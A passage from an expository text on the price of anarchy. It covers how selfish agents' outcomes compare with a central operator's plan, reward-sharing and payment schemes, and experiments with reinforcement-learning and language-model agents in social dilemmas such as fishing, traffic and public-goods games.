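When the condition fails, the gap depends on how much this harm varies from place to place along the equilibrium. If $K$ measures that variation, the gap is at least a constant times $K^4$ and, under extra convexity assumptions, at most a constant times $K$. These bounds are far apart for small $K$, differing by a factor of 1,000 at $K = 0.1$ before the constants are included. The bounds are more useful for identifying when the gap must be small than for predicting its size. Cardaliaguet and Rainer bound the difference rather than the ratio because, in their setting, the ratio "does not seem to make much sense".

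### Estimating the gap by training

Most simulated environments are too large to solve, and no theorem covers them. Researchers can instead train one set of agents on their own rewards and another on the common objective, then compare the results. Parikh, Nigam and colleagues did this in *Context-Aware Inefficiency of Self-Interested Agents in UAV Wildfire Fighting*, using simulated drones that drop retardant on burning trees.

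The forest was a grid of 15 × 15 trees with two drones. Each drone lost 0.5 for every tree that caught fire in its own region and 0.1 for every tree elsewhere. Under the common objective, the loss was 0.5 for any tree. After each team had trained for 20 million steps, 5,000 fires were simulated from every possible starting location, and a separate ratio was computed for each location.

| Scenario | Average ratio | Largest departure from the average |
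|---|---|---|
| Two small regions on the same side | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| The same, with larger regions | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Regions on opposite sides | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| Opposite sides, weaker retardant | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Opposite sides, fiercer fire | 1.30 | 0.61 |

The averages don't show how much the ratio varies with where a fire starts. With weaker retardant, the ratio at the worst starting location was 3.02, meaning the self-interested drones lost about three times as much as the cooperative ones. The ratio was highest for fires that started between the two regions when the regions were small, and inside one of them when they were larger. An agency that could take over only a few fires would need the ratio for each location to choose well.

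Parikh and colleagues also tried larger teams and found the highest ratios with six drones in three groups. They suggest that the number of groups matters most, but forest size and fire speed also changed between these tests.

The drones' ratios combine the effect of what the drones value with the effect of each drone maximising its own reward. An operator that maximised the sum of the two drones' rewards would value a tree at 0.6 in either region and 0.2 outside both, so it would also favour the regions. Part of the measured loss may come from what the drones value, and that part would remain if one operator maximised their summed rewards. Training a third team on that sum would separate the two effects.

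A more serious problem arises when the benchmark falls short of the optimum. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors over a century of climate risk. With the default settings, the measured price of anarchy was close to 1, and even extreme rewards for green investment hardly changed the outcome. A ratio near 1 can mean that there is no conflict or that training failed to find the better plan.

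Duque and colleagues analysed a simplified version of the simulation. If spending on climate protection is too ineffective, it is not worthwhile even for the group. If it is very effective, companies do it out of self-interest. In between, it benefits the group but not the company that pays. They then made protection 70 times as effective in the full simulation, and a gap appeared.

Agents trained on the sum of all rewards, the obvious benchmark, did well with up to two companies and two investors. In larger groups, they ended with less total wealth than agents trained by Advantage Alignment, a method that keeps separate rewards but steers learning towards actions that also benefit the others. Dividing the summed-reward agents' total by that of selfish agents would therefore have understated how far the selfish agents fell short of what was achievable there.

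The self-interested side of the comparison can also mislead, because training may not settle at an equilibrium. *Preference graphs* (2025) describes a game with a single equilibrium in which a standard learning process ends up in a cycle of six joint actions. The total along the cycle can be arbitrarily higher than at the equilibrium.

A careful estimate would go through these steps:

1. Fix the aggregate, the discount factor, the starting states, and what each agent may observe and remember.
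2. Train the agents on their own rewards many times from different random starts, since different runs may reach different equilibria.
3. Test each run by freezing all the agents but one and retraining that one. Discard runs in which it gains much, and take the lowest total among the rest.
4. Train the benchmark in several ways, for example with one controller for all the agents, with separate agents on the summed reward, and with other learning methods. Keep the highest total from any run, including the selfish ones.
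5. Evaluate both sets of policies on the same rewards and starting states, and report the two totals as well as the ratio.

Missing the worst equilibrium or the best plan makes the measured ratio too low. In the pond, for example, training the benchmark with a discount factor of 0.4 to speed up learning would produce an operator that overfishes, and the measured ratio would be exactly 1. Parikh and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as a lower bound, assuming that both kinds of training converged. The ratio can also come out too high if the agents have not learned to pursue their own rewards well, and the third step guards against this.

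### When the ratio itself misleads

Adding a constant to an agent's reward at every step changes the ratio but none of the agent's choices. An example is a fixed wage or licence fee that each agent at the pond receives or pays at every step, whether the pond is full or empty.

| Wage or fee per step | Operator's total | Equilibrium total | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage of 1 | 60 | 51.58 | 1.16 | 8.42 |
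| None | 40 | 31.58 | 1.27 | 8.42 |
| Fee of 1.5 | 10 | 1.58 | 6.33 | 8.42 |
| Fee of 1.6 | 8 | −0.42 | −19 | 8.42 |

The agents fish the same way in all four rows. A ratio is meaningful only if zero has a natural interpretation, such as no catch or no travel time, and both totals are far from zero and have the same sign. Comparing ratios between two environments is risky because one designer may have included a fixed cost that the other left out, which shifts the zero point.

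The difference between an agent's utility under the operator's plan and in equilibrium does not depend on the zero point of utility, but it does depend on the unit of utility, so it needs translating into something familiar. In the fish war, rewards are logarithms of catches below 1, so they are negative. Starting from the operator's steady stock, each agent's utility is −20.89 under the operator's plan and −21.93 in equilibrium. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.95, which would seem to put the equilibrium ahead of the optimum. Measuring the fish in units a thousand times smaller changes the utilities to 48.18 and 47.14 and the ratio to 1.02. The difference is 1.04 in both cases, which is equivalent to losing about a tenth of the catch.

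## Changing the agents' utilities to reach the operator's outcome

An operator who cannot choose the agents' actions may still be able to change what each agent gains from them. In the pond example, the operator wants to move two agents from both overfishing, which yields a total of 31.58, to both showing restraint, which yields 40. The smallest change is to make each agent count part of the other's reward as its own. Larger changes charge or pay each agent for the effects of its actions, which requires more information and someone who can enforce the payments.

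### Concern for the other agents

Suppose each agent maximises its own utility plus $w$ times the other's, where $w$ is the concern weight. An agent that leaves joint restraint, the operator's plan, gains 0.69 and lowers its neighbour's utility by 6.21. Leaving stops being worthwhile once $6.21w$ reaches 0.69, so a weight of $w = 1/9$ is enough to make that plan an equilibrium.

Joint overfishing also remains an equilibrium unless $w$ is above 11/27, or about 0.41, because an agent that stopped overfishing alone would lose 2.00 and give its neighbour 4.90. Between the two weights, the outcome depends on how the agents start. A pair that begins by choosing at random moves towards restraint only if $w$ is above 0.29.

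Agents with weights in this middle range restrain themselves if their neighbour does and overfish if it overfishes. An agent with $w = 0.5$ restrains itself even beside a selfish neighbour. The total is then 34.48, better than under joint overfishing, but the caring agent gets 13.79 instead of 15.79, while the selfish one gets 20.69. This gives the caring agent's owner a reason to lower its weight.

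Concern works more gradually in the fish war, where agents can catch any amount. The share of the stock that two agents leave in the water is

$$\frac{s}{x} = \frac{ab\,(1+w)}{2 - ab\,(1-w)}.$$

With the earlier numbers, this is 29% at $w=0$, 38% at $w=0.5$ and 44% at $w=0.9$. It reaches the operator's 45% only at $w=1$. At the operator's plan, an agent that catches slightly more gains exactly as much as the other agent loses. It will therefore take the extra fish if it weights its own utility even slightly more than the other's.

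More concern can also lead to a worse outcome. Suppose two agents each choose A or B. They get 4 each if both choose B and 2 each if both choose A. If they differ, the one on B gets 3 and the one on A gets 0. Selfish agents always choose B, for a total of 8. Once $w$ reaches 1/2, both choosing A, for a total of 4, is also an equilibrium, because an agent that moved to B alone would gain 1 but reduce the other's payoff by 2.

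*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) finds this pattern in whole classes of games. As concern grows, the worst-case price of anarchy rises in congestion games with linear delays and in games where agents share the cost of facilities. It falls in some simpler congestion games, where every agent picks one resource from the same list. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies traffic in which some drivers care only about the total and the rest only about themselves. On the networks it analyses, the worst-case harm from adding altruists is greatest when they make up exactly half the traffic, and disappears as their share approaches 0 or 1.

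### How much concern a game needs

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure the conflict in a game by the concern needed to resolve it. They add a fraction $\alpha$ of the total to every agent's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some equilibrium achieves the best total. With two agents, the modified utility is

$$V_1 + \alpha(V_1 + V_2) = (1+\alpha)\Big[V_1 + \frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}V_2\Big],$$

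so the concern weight is $w = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. The same conversion holds for any number of agents.

Apt and Schäfer define the appeal factor of a profitable deviation by one agent from the best plan as the agent's gain divided by the fall in the total. The selfishness level is the largest appeal factor among these deviations. If there are several best plans, it is the smallest of their largest appeal factors. In the pond, the only deviation that needs checking raises one agent's utility by 0.69 and lowers the total by 5.52, so the selfishness level is 1/8, which corresponds to $w = 1/9$.

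This measure avoids a weakness of the price of anarchy, which a licence fee at the pond changes without changing anyone's behaviour. The selfishness level stays at 1/8. The two measures can also differ on which problems are harder. Suppose $n$ people each decide how much to pay into a fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally. The price of anarchy is 2 for any group of more than two people, but the concern weight needed for full contributions is 1/3 with four people and approaches 1/2 as the group grows, since each person gets back a smaller share of what they pay in.

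The selfishness level is infinite for some games, which corresponds to $w = 1$. Apt and Schäfer show this for a standard version of the tragedy of the commons and for firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. In these games, as in the fish war, agents can adjust their actions by arbitrarily small amounts.

A finite selfishness level guarantees only that some equilibrium is good. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, ask for more, namely that each agent's part of the best plan be its best choice whatever the others do. They also replace concern with a contract. Before play starts, each of the $n$ agents commits to keep a share $s$ of its future rewards and to divide the rest equally among the others. An agent then counts its own reward $s$ times and each other agent's $(1-s)/(n-1)$ times, so

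$$w = \frac{1-s}{(n-1)\,s}.$$

The self-interest level is the largest share that agents can keep while the contract still works. The table gives the pond's two thresholds in each measure.

| Measure | Restraint is an equilibrium | Restraint is best whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Concern weight $w$ | 1/9 | 11/27 |
| Fraction of the total added, $\alpha$ | 1/8 | 11/16 |
| Share of its own reward an agent keeps, $s$ | 90% | 71% |

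The pond's agents could remove the bad equilibrium by each handing over 30% of their rewards. A contract about rewards is simpler than one about actions, which would have to specify every agent's action in every state. Willis and colleagues also let agents give different shares to different recipients. With a suitable pattern of transfers, a larger group doesn't always have to share more, but in other games large groups have to share almost everything.

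### Reward exchange among trained agents

In games too large to solve, researchers have to estimate the self-interest level by training agents. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, did this in three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of tests for multi-agent learning. They first trained selfish agents, adding one at a time, then made the agents share more and more of their rewards and recorded when the total reward recovered. Starting from selfish behaviour makes the test demanding, because if the agents can learn to abandon it, there is probably no selfish equilibrium left for them to get stuck in.

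In Commons Harvest, seven agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Apples grow back faster when more are left in a patch, and an emptied patch never recovers. Groups of up to four selfish agents kept the patches alive in all five training runs, but performance collapsed with five to seven agents. In Clean Up, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river. The table gives the average total reward over five runs for several levels of sharing.

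| Share of its own reward each agent keeps | Concern weight | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 29% | 0.4 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 22% | 0.6 | 524 | 4,289 |

Willis and colleagues estimate the self-interest level at 29–33% in Commons Harvest and 25–29% in Clean Up. The Commons Harvest estimate is firmer because the total at 33% was far lower and varied widely between runs, so some groups escaped the selfish equilibrium and others probably did not. In Clean Up, the total at 29% was lower than the best total with a p-value of 0.06, which met the researchers' cut-off of 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, the estimate would have started at 29%.

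Agents with a full team reward, who each keep one seventh of their own reward and count everyone equally, did no better. In a separate test that started from agents trained alone, agents that shared only as much as the self-interest level requires achieved the highest totals in both environments. Willis and colleagues suggest that a full team reward makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped, because six sevenths of what it receives comes from the others' rewards. Some agents may then learn to do nothing.

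The cooperative totals are also below the operator's optimum. In Commons Harvest, one agent alone collected more than seven cooperating agents did together. Under a team reward, all seven would have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner while the seventh followed the policy it had learned when alone.

An agent that looks idle may still be useful. In one Clean Up run, an agent became a full-time cleaner, picking no apples and living on its share of the others' harvest. An engineer can tell a specialist from an idle agent by removing the agent and rerunning the simulation, because the total falls only if the agent was contributing.

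In the third environment, five agents could eat red mushrooms, which gave 1 to the eater, or green ones, which gave 2 divided equally among all five. Eating a mushroom made more of the same colour grow. Eating green gave the eater only 0.4 immediately, but the eater gained again when others ate the extra green mushrooms. Even a purely selfish agent therefore did better with green in the long run, so this was not a dilemma. Agents trained without the gradual introduction of others still ate almost only red, because the later benefits came too late for them to connect with eating green.

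Sharing rewards slightly lowered the total in this environment. Low totals among selfish agents can therefore come from poor learning rather than conflicting interests. If more sharing does not help, the engineer should check the learning method before changing the incentives further.

### Concern combined with fairness

Xu and colleagues, who replaced the sum of utilities with the sum of their logarithms, also gave each agent a concern weight. An agent maximises the logarithm of its own utility plus $w$ times the sum of the others' logarithms. For two-agent dilemmas, they calculate the weight that makes cooperation an equilibrium as

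$$w = \frac{\ln T - \ln R}{\ln R - \ln S},$$

where $R$ is each agent's payoff when both cooperate, and $T$ and $S$ are the payoffs of the defector and the cooperator when only one defects.

The pond's utilities of 20, 20.69 and 13.79 give $w = 0.09$, slightly less than the 1/9 needed with plain sums. But the formula only considers an agent that switches entirely to overfishing. If agents can also overfish occasionally, the threshold is again 1/9, so at $w = 0.1$ an agent could still gain by doing so. The logarithms therefore don't make restraint easier to sustain in the pond, where the agents are identical. They matter more for how agents learn and how unequal the result is.

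Xu and colleagues tested this in Clean Up with seven agents. The agents collected about 120 apples per episode when they all maximised the sum of logarithms, compared with about 40 when they all maximised the plain sum. With the plain sum, two agents did all the harvesting while the rest cleaned the river or did nothing, and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone gets the same, was close to 0.8.

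The agents trained to maximise the sum did not find the best policy for it, since agents trained on the fairness objective got a higher total. Xu and colleagues trained for only 300,000 steps, whereas Willis and colleagues used 18 million at each stage of training and did get a high total from a team reward. The experiment by Xu and colleagues is therefore evidence that agents learn faster with the fairness objective, but only weak evidence about the results of longer training. Full concern again did worse than partial concern. Of the weights tested with the logarithmic objective, 0.7 gave the most apples and 1 gave the fewest.

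### Making the exchange hold

Reward exchange works only if the agents hand over what they promised. A pond agent that hides part of its catch keeps all of what it hides, so it again has a reason to overfish. A mismatch between the reports and the environment is a sign of hiding, for example when the pond is empty more often than the declared catches can explain. Larger groups also have to deal with agents that refuse to sign the agreement, which is the problem that breaks up large fishing coalitions.

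Companies can already make concern for each other enforceable by buying each other's shares. If two firms each own a fraction $v$ of the other, each has a concern weight of $v$. If $k$ firms each own a fraction $v$ of every other, the weight is $v/(1-(k-2)v)$, because each firm's profits include a share of its partners' profits, which in turn include shares of other firms' profits. Three firms with 20% stakes in each other therefore have a weight of 0.25.

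Dai, Benchekroun and Dahmouni (2024), in *On the impact of cross-ownership in a common property renewable resource oligopoly*, model firms that fish one stock, sell in one market and own parts of each other, with Iceland's large seafood companies as an example. In their model, cross-ownership always leads to a larger stock in the long run. It also gives the firms a reason to sell less and keep prices high, which is why regulators usually worry about it. If the stock grows slowly enough, the effect on the stock outweighs this incentive and the firms eventually sell more fish than they would as independent rivals, so buyers gain too.

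The agents could also learn how much to share. In *D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2022), each agent decides how to distribute its own losses among the group, starting with none passed on. Every so often, an agent tries a slightly different distribution for a while. If its results get worse, it moves in the opposite direction, and otherwise it changes nothing. The method improved results for both the group and its individual members in several games, including a road network with Braess's paradox.

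Gemp and colleagues guarantee only that the transfers always add up to zero. They cite the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that no mechanism can always achieve the best total, balance its budget, get agents to take part voluntarily and make honest behaviour an equilibrium, so a designer has to choose which of these to give up.

### Rewards for the difference an agent makes

A concern weight passes on everything that happens to the other agents, including what the agent did not cause. A marginal-cost reward counts only the harm the agent causes. For cars in traffic, let $e_j(u)$ be car $j$'s travel time when the cars choose routes $u$, and $e_j(u^{-i})$ its travel time when car $i$ is missing. Car $i$'s reward is

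$$r_i = -e_i(u) - \beta \sum_{j \neq i}\big[e_j(u) - e_j(u^{-i})\big].$$

The sum is the total delay that car $i$ adds to everyone else. Its second term is calculated without car $i$, so it does not depend on the route car $i$ takes. The weight $\beta$ therefore produces the same equilibria as a concern weight of the same size. The signal differs because subtracting the second term removes delays that would have happened without car $i$.

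At $\beta = 1$, when a car changes its route, its own reward changes by the same amount as the total. The best plan is therefore an equilibrium, but worse plans can also be equilibria, as with the two robots that found one treasure when they could have found two.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, tested this reward in simulations of two real road networks, Ingolstadt with 1,035 vehicles and Provins with 523. Each vehicle had four routes to choose from. Simulated human drivers first learned their routes over 300 days. Some of them then switched to autonomous cars, which trained for another 10,000 days. The table shows how travel times in Ingolstadt compared with those before the switch when 40% of the cars were autonomous.

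| Autonomous cars' reward | Human drivers | Autonomous cars | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own travel time only | 1.7% slower | 3.7% faster | 0.5% faster |
| Marginal cost added with $\beta = 0.1$ | 1.1% slower | 3.8% faster | 0.9% faster |

The reduction in harm to human drivers is about three times the variation between training runs. The gain for the autonomous cars is far smaller than that variation, so the evidence that they also benefit from caring about others is weak. The direction was the same in Provins.

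When Psarou and colleagues raised the weight $\beta$ to 0.2 in Ingolstadt, human drivers gained another 0.1 percentage points, but the autonomous cars lost 1.3 and the overall result was worse than with selfish cars. In Provins, a weight of 1 also worsened the overall travel time. At that weight each car's reward follows the total exactly, so a mismatch between the two cannot explain the result. The cars had either settled into a poor equilibrium or failed to learn from a signal that adds up small changes in hundreds of travel times.

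The model also assumes that human drivers keep the same habits after the autonomous cars arrive. Real drivers would respond, which could cancel part of the benefit, as with Wan's small fleets.

The calculation takes a lot of computing, because every autonomous car needs its own simulation of each day without it. About 414 cars over 10,000 days require 4.1 million extra simulations. Psarou and colleagues therefore applied the reward only to the cars whose routes affected the total most. When 40% of the autonomous cars received it, the number of simulations fell by about 40% and human drivers were 1.25% slower. When only the top 10% received it, they were 0.2% slower than the human drivers they had replaced, while the other autonomous cars were 4.2% faster, so a passenger in one of the chosen cars would do better to switch to one of the others.

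Marginal-cost rewards can also help when each agent's interest already matches the group's. Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used a two-road network where one road is the best choice for each car and for the group. Ten selfish autonomous cars often failed to learn this and averaged 62–66 seconds per trip. With marginal-cost rewards, they averaged 57–60 seconds. In the larger network of Saint-Arnoult, where individual and group interests differ, total travel time fell by only about 0.02%.

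### Charges and subsidies

An authority can charge agents for harmful actions instead of changing their programs. On Pigou's two roads, a toll of 0.5 on the variable road makes drivers indifferent between the roads when half use each, which is the operator's plan. Garrido-Merchán notes that the gap between independent learners and a central planner is not a fault in the learning, so closing it requires a toll rather than a better learning algorithm.

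The average travel time falls from 1 to 0.75, but the toll alone leaves the drivers no better off. Half spend 1 on the slow road, and the other half spend 0.5 on the variable road and pay a toll of 0.5. The whole gain is in the toll revenue, an average of 0.25 per car, so drivers benefit only if the authority returns the money or spends it on them.

In the pond, a charge of 0.1 for each act of overfishing is enough to sustain joint restraint, since an agent that overfishes gains 1 now and loses 0.9 later. A charge of 0.38 also removes the bad equilibrium. The table compares this charge with two other rules, with the amounts rounded up.

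| Rule in the pond | Sustains restraint | Also removes joint overfishing | Payments once both restrain themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge for each act of overfishing | 0.10 | 0.38 | None |
| Subsidy for each act of restraint | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.58 per step |
| Charge to both agents whenever the pond is empty | 0.23 | 1.23 | None |

Nobody pays a credible charge, because nobody overfishes. A subsidy can be smaller than the charge because it makes a full pond more valuable, but the authority has to pay it at every step. At 0.29 per agent, the payments are worth 5.8 in total, over two thirds of the 8.42 that the agents gain by fishing less. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) reports a simulation in which a simple subsidy got a learning agent to pollute less and raised welfare significantly. Welfare there is the sum of both sides' rewards, so the subsidy cancels out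 and we can't tell from the result whether the payer gained overall.

The charge on an empty pond is useful when an authority cannot see who overfished, but it also punishes agents who did not overfish, and it would make the agents pay for droughts. An authority should set a charge higher than the smallest one that makes the good plan an equilibrium. As the table shows, two agents that already overfish will continue, and pay, if the charge is between 0.10 and 0.38. Steady revenue from a charge meant to prevent overfishing is a sign that the agents are stuck in the bad equilibrium.

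### Payments that also bring out information

Sometimes an operator can choose the actions but lacks information that the agents have. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) gives the example of a taxi dispatcher who assigns drivers to customers. The best plan depends on where every taxi is, and a driver may lie about their location to get more fares.

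In their first mechanism, every agent reports its state at each step. The dispatcher carries out the best joint action for the reported states and pays each agent the sum of the others' rewards. Each agent's own reward plus its payment therefore equals the total reward. The dispatcher's plan maximises that total when the reports are true, so an agent that expects the others to be honest cannot gain by lying. The drawback is the size of the payments, which for ten drivers come to nine times what the whole fleet earns.

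The second mechanism subtracts a fixed charge from each payment. The charge is what the planner expects the other agents to earn under the best plan, calculated from the starting state. No agent can influence the charge, so each still does best by being honest, and payments and charges cancel out on average.

The payments and charges need not cancel in a particular run. In an example by Cavallo and colleagues, agent 2 earns 0.4 per step from its own work. Agent 1 turns out to earn either 1 or 0 per step for ever, with equal probability. Agent 2 receives agent 1's reward and pays a charge of 0.5, so it ends up with either 0.9 or −0.1 per step. In the second case it would prefer to quit. The mechanism therefore needs a way to hold agents to the agreement, unless the system regularly returns to a known state where they can sign up again, such as all taxis being in the depot each morning.

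*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) solves the quitting problem by recalculating the charge every period. Each agent pays for the harm its presence causes the others from that point on. Suppose three agents need the same machine for one period each, their tasks are worth 10, 6 and 4, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best plan does the most valuable task first. This delays the other two tasks by one period and lowers their combined discounted value by $0.1 \times (6 + 0.9 \times 4) = 0.96$, so the first agent pays 0.96. The second pays 0.4 when its turn comes, and the third pays nothing.

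If the third agent claimed a value above 10 to go first, it would gain 0.76 by finishing two periods earlier but pay 1.54 for delaying the other two, so it does better to tell the truth. Under this mechanism no agent ever wants to leave, and the planner never has to add money. However, the planner collects a surplus, and returning it in a way that depends on the agents' reports could give them a reason to lie again. Bergemann and Välimäki cite a mechanism by Athey and Segal that balances the budget in every period, but under that mechanism the agents may need to be patient to stay willing to take part.

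Both mechanisms assume that utility can be paid in money and that all the agents discount at the same rate. The planner also has to solve the whole joint problem, and Bergemann and Välimäki's planner has to solve it again for each agent with that agent left out. Cavallo and colleagues describe one case where this is manageable, in which only one agent acts at a time and nothing changes for the others while they wait. The planner can then calculate a separate score for each agent, called a Gittins index, and let the agent with the highest score act.

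The planner must also be able to carry out the joint action and collect what the agents owe, and in many systems nobody has that power. A fisheries commission could work out what each state should pay for the harm its mackerel catch does to the others, but a state that sets its own quota can also refuse to pay.

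## What language-model agents do when told to serve themselves or the group

The agents in the pond maximise a number. A language-model agent gets its objective from a few sentences of instructions and from training that ended before the game began, and it may also misjudge the game. The equilibrium and the operator's plan still give exact predictions for such agents, and researchers have checked these predictions in games small enough to solve. Each agent in these games has its own payoff, whereas the agents in the orchestrated teams described earlier all worked on one task for one owner.

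### Selfish and collective instructions in groups of up to 256

Willis and colleagues, who described the many assistants that share one service, simulated such situations with the models Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each model wrote a strategy for the whole game in plain language and then turned it into a program, instead of choosing a move in every round. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, using four synonyms for each attitude. Each model wrote 512 programs per attitude and game, for a total of 9,216. The programs took almost no compute to run, so the groups could have up to 256 members.

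The programs played three games of 20 rounds. In every round an agent either cooperated or defected, and it learned only how many others had cooperated in the previous round.

- **Public goods:** an agent keeps 1 or pays it into a shared fund that doubles the money, as in the earlier example. A contributor gets back 0.5 of its own 1 in a group of 4, and 0.03 in a group of 64. In equilibrium nobody contributes.
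- **Collective risk:** an agent that does not contribute gets 1, and everyone gets 2 more if at least half the group contributes. If agents do not randomise, a round has two kinds of equilibrium: nobody contributes, or exactly half do. The second is also the operator's plan.
- **Common pool:** an agent takes a small or a double share of a stock that regrows. If everyone takes the small share, the stock stays full. If everyone takes the double share in one round, it is gone for good.

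Willis and colleagues first mixed each model's collective and selfish programs in every proportion. Welfare fell as the selfish share grew, though how soon depended on the model. In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish programs cooperated often enough to do well without collective ones, while groups of Claude's or GPT's programs collapsed once the collective share fell to about 40%. In the collective-risk game, purely collective groups did not match a single operator because too many programs contributed, and welfare was highest when only about half were collective. An operator would choose which half contributes, which anonymous agents cannot do.

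In the next experiment, each of 512 users had a model and an attitude and could switch to another user's. In every generation their assistants played four games, and each user then compared results with one other user, picked at random. A user copied the other's model and attitude with probability 1/2 if both had earned the same, and with probability at most 0.73 if the other had earned far more. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations. Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest possible total to 100% for the highest.

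| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

In the large groups, the equilibrium with no cooperation describes the first two games well. Its welfare is 0% in the public goods game and 24% in the collective-risk game, where it is above zero because the worst outcome on the scale is a group that falls one contributor short of the threshold. The assistants' result of 23% in the collective-risk game therefore means that they almost never reached the threshold, although reaching it exactly was also an equilibrium.

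Small groups did better because collective users were more likely to be grouped only with each other. If half the users are collective, one in sixteen groups of four contains only collective users, while a group of 64 practically never does. These all-collective groups earn more than the rest, and other users copy their members. The results barely changed when each assistant played 16 games per generation instead of four. Stronger imitation generally left fewer collective users. The simulation assumes that users know what others earn and can switch freely, so it is a better guide to which way users would shift than to how fast.

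### Contributions that ignore the stakes

Agents that choose in every round could respond to incentives more closely than a program written in advance. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, with five models in another collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each, and each puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, with probability $p$ everyone loses what they kept.

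If nobody contributes, each player expects $40(1-p)$. If everyone pays a fair share of 20, each keeps 20. The operator therefore has the players pay nothing when $p$ is below 1/2 and exactly 120 in total when it is above. Everyone paying nothing is an equilibrium whenever $p$ is below 1, and everyone paying the fair share is also an equilibrium when $p$ is at least 1/2. At $p = 0.9$, each player expects 4 in the first equilibrium and 20 in the second, so the price of anarchy is 5.

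Four of the five models contributed about 20 at every positive risk. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, where a contribution helps nobody. Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per agent in groups made up of copies of one model.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, only own payoff counts | Risk of 0.1, only own payoff counts | Risk of 0.9, only own payoff counts |
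|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Operator's plan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

When there was no risk, the new instruction sharply cut contributions for three models, but neutral wording without the stated goal did not. At a risk of 0.1, Claude and Gemini still contributed the full share, which a very cautious player might also do. Only GPT-5.6 Luna raised its contribution from a low level at low risk to the fair share at high risk.

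Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly when asked in separate calls which plan earned more on average. Their answers changed with the risk but their contributions hardly changed, so a model that can calculate the best response does not necessarily play it.

To test best responses directly, Huynh and colleagues placed one model beside five scripted partners. The target is out of reach if the partners never contribute, and they reach it alone if they always contribute 4, so in both cases the model's best response is to contribute nothing. No model consistently did so. Qwen contributed 30 of its 40 units beside partners who gave nothing, 12 of them after the history had made clear that the pool would fail. Over 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played optimally in 186, and in all of those the optimum was the fair share. So when Gemini's groups match the operator's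 plan at high risk, they do so out of a habit of splitting the target equally, which wastes money at low risk.

The habit also leaves no margin for an agent that contributes less. Groups of six Gemini agents never missed the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. Agents that contribute less than others in their group earn more, so when Huynh and colleagues simulated imitation in a population of six, which is a single group, it favoured Qwen. At a risk of 0.9, the selected models reached the target in 47% of games, against 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, still playing in groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents could copy members of more successful groups. Willis and colleagues also found that small groups within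 a large population did better.

### A shared resource and a pre-filled answer

*Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a common-pool game in which four players choose once, simultaneously, how much to take, from 0 to 30. If they take $X$ in total, the group earns $2.3X - 0.025X^2$, which they divide in proportion to what each took. At the equilibrium each player takes 18.4 and the group earns 33.9. At the optimum each takes 11.5 and the group earns 52.9, so the price of anarchy is 1.56.

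Seven models, with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, favoured amounts far from both the optimum of 11 and the equilibrium of 18. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to six amounts, including these two. Three models favoured 30 and four favoured 0. Taking 30 is a best response only if the other three players take 32 or less in total, and taking 0 is never a best response. In a comparable experiment, people took 14.4 on average, between the optimum and the equilibrium.

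The framing that affected the models' choices was the wording around a pre-filled answer, with the objective unchanged. When the prompt already contained an amount and said neutrally that the player could change it, the probability of choosing that amount rose by 0.53 on average. It rose by 0.70 if the prompt presented the amount as the system's suggestion, and by 0.42 if it told the player to "select whatever number you prefer". The difference between wordings could be much larger for a single model. Llama 3.3 chose a pre-filled 18 with probability 0.99 under the neutral wording and 0.00 when told to select whatever number it preferred.

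Pre-filling the optimum of 11 lowered the models' average extraction by 5.5, compared with 1.5 for people. Pre-filling 23 raised it by 3.3, compared with 5.4 for people. An interface designer can therefore shift these agents towards or away from the operator's plan without changing any payoff. Montero-Porras and colleagues tested only first choices, and in the experiment with people the default's effect faded over later rounds.

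### Reserves and fish stocks

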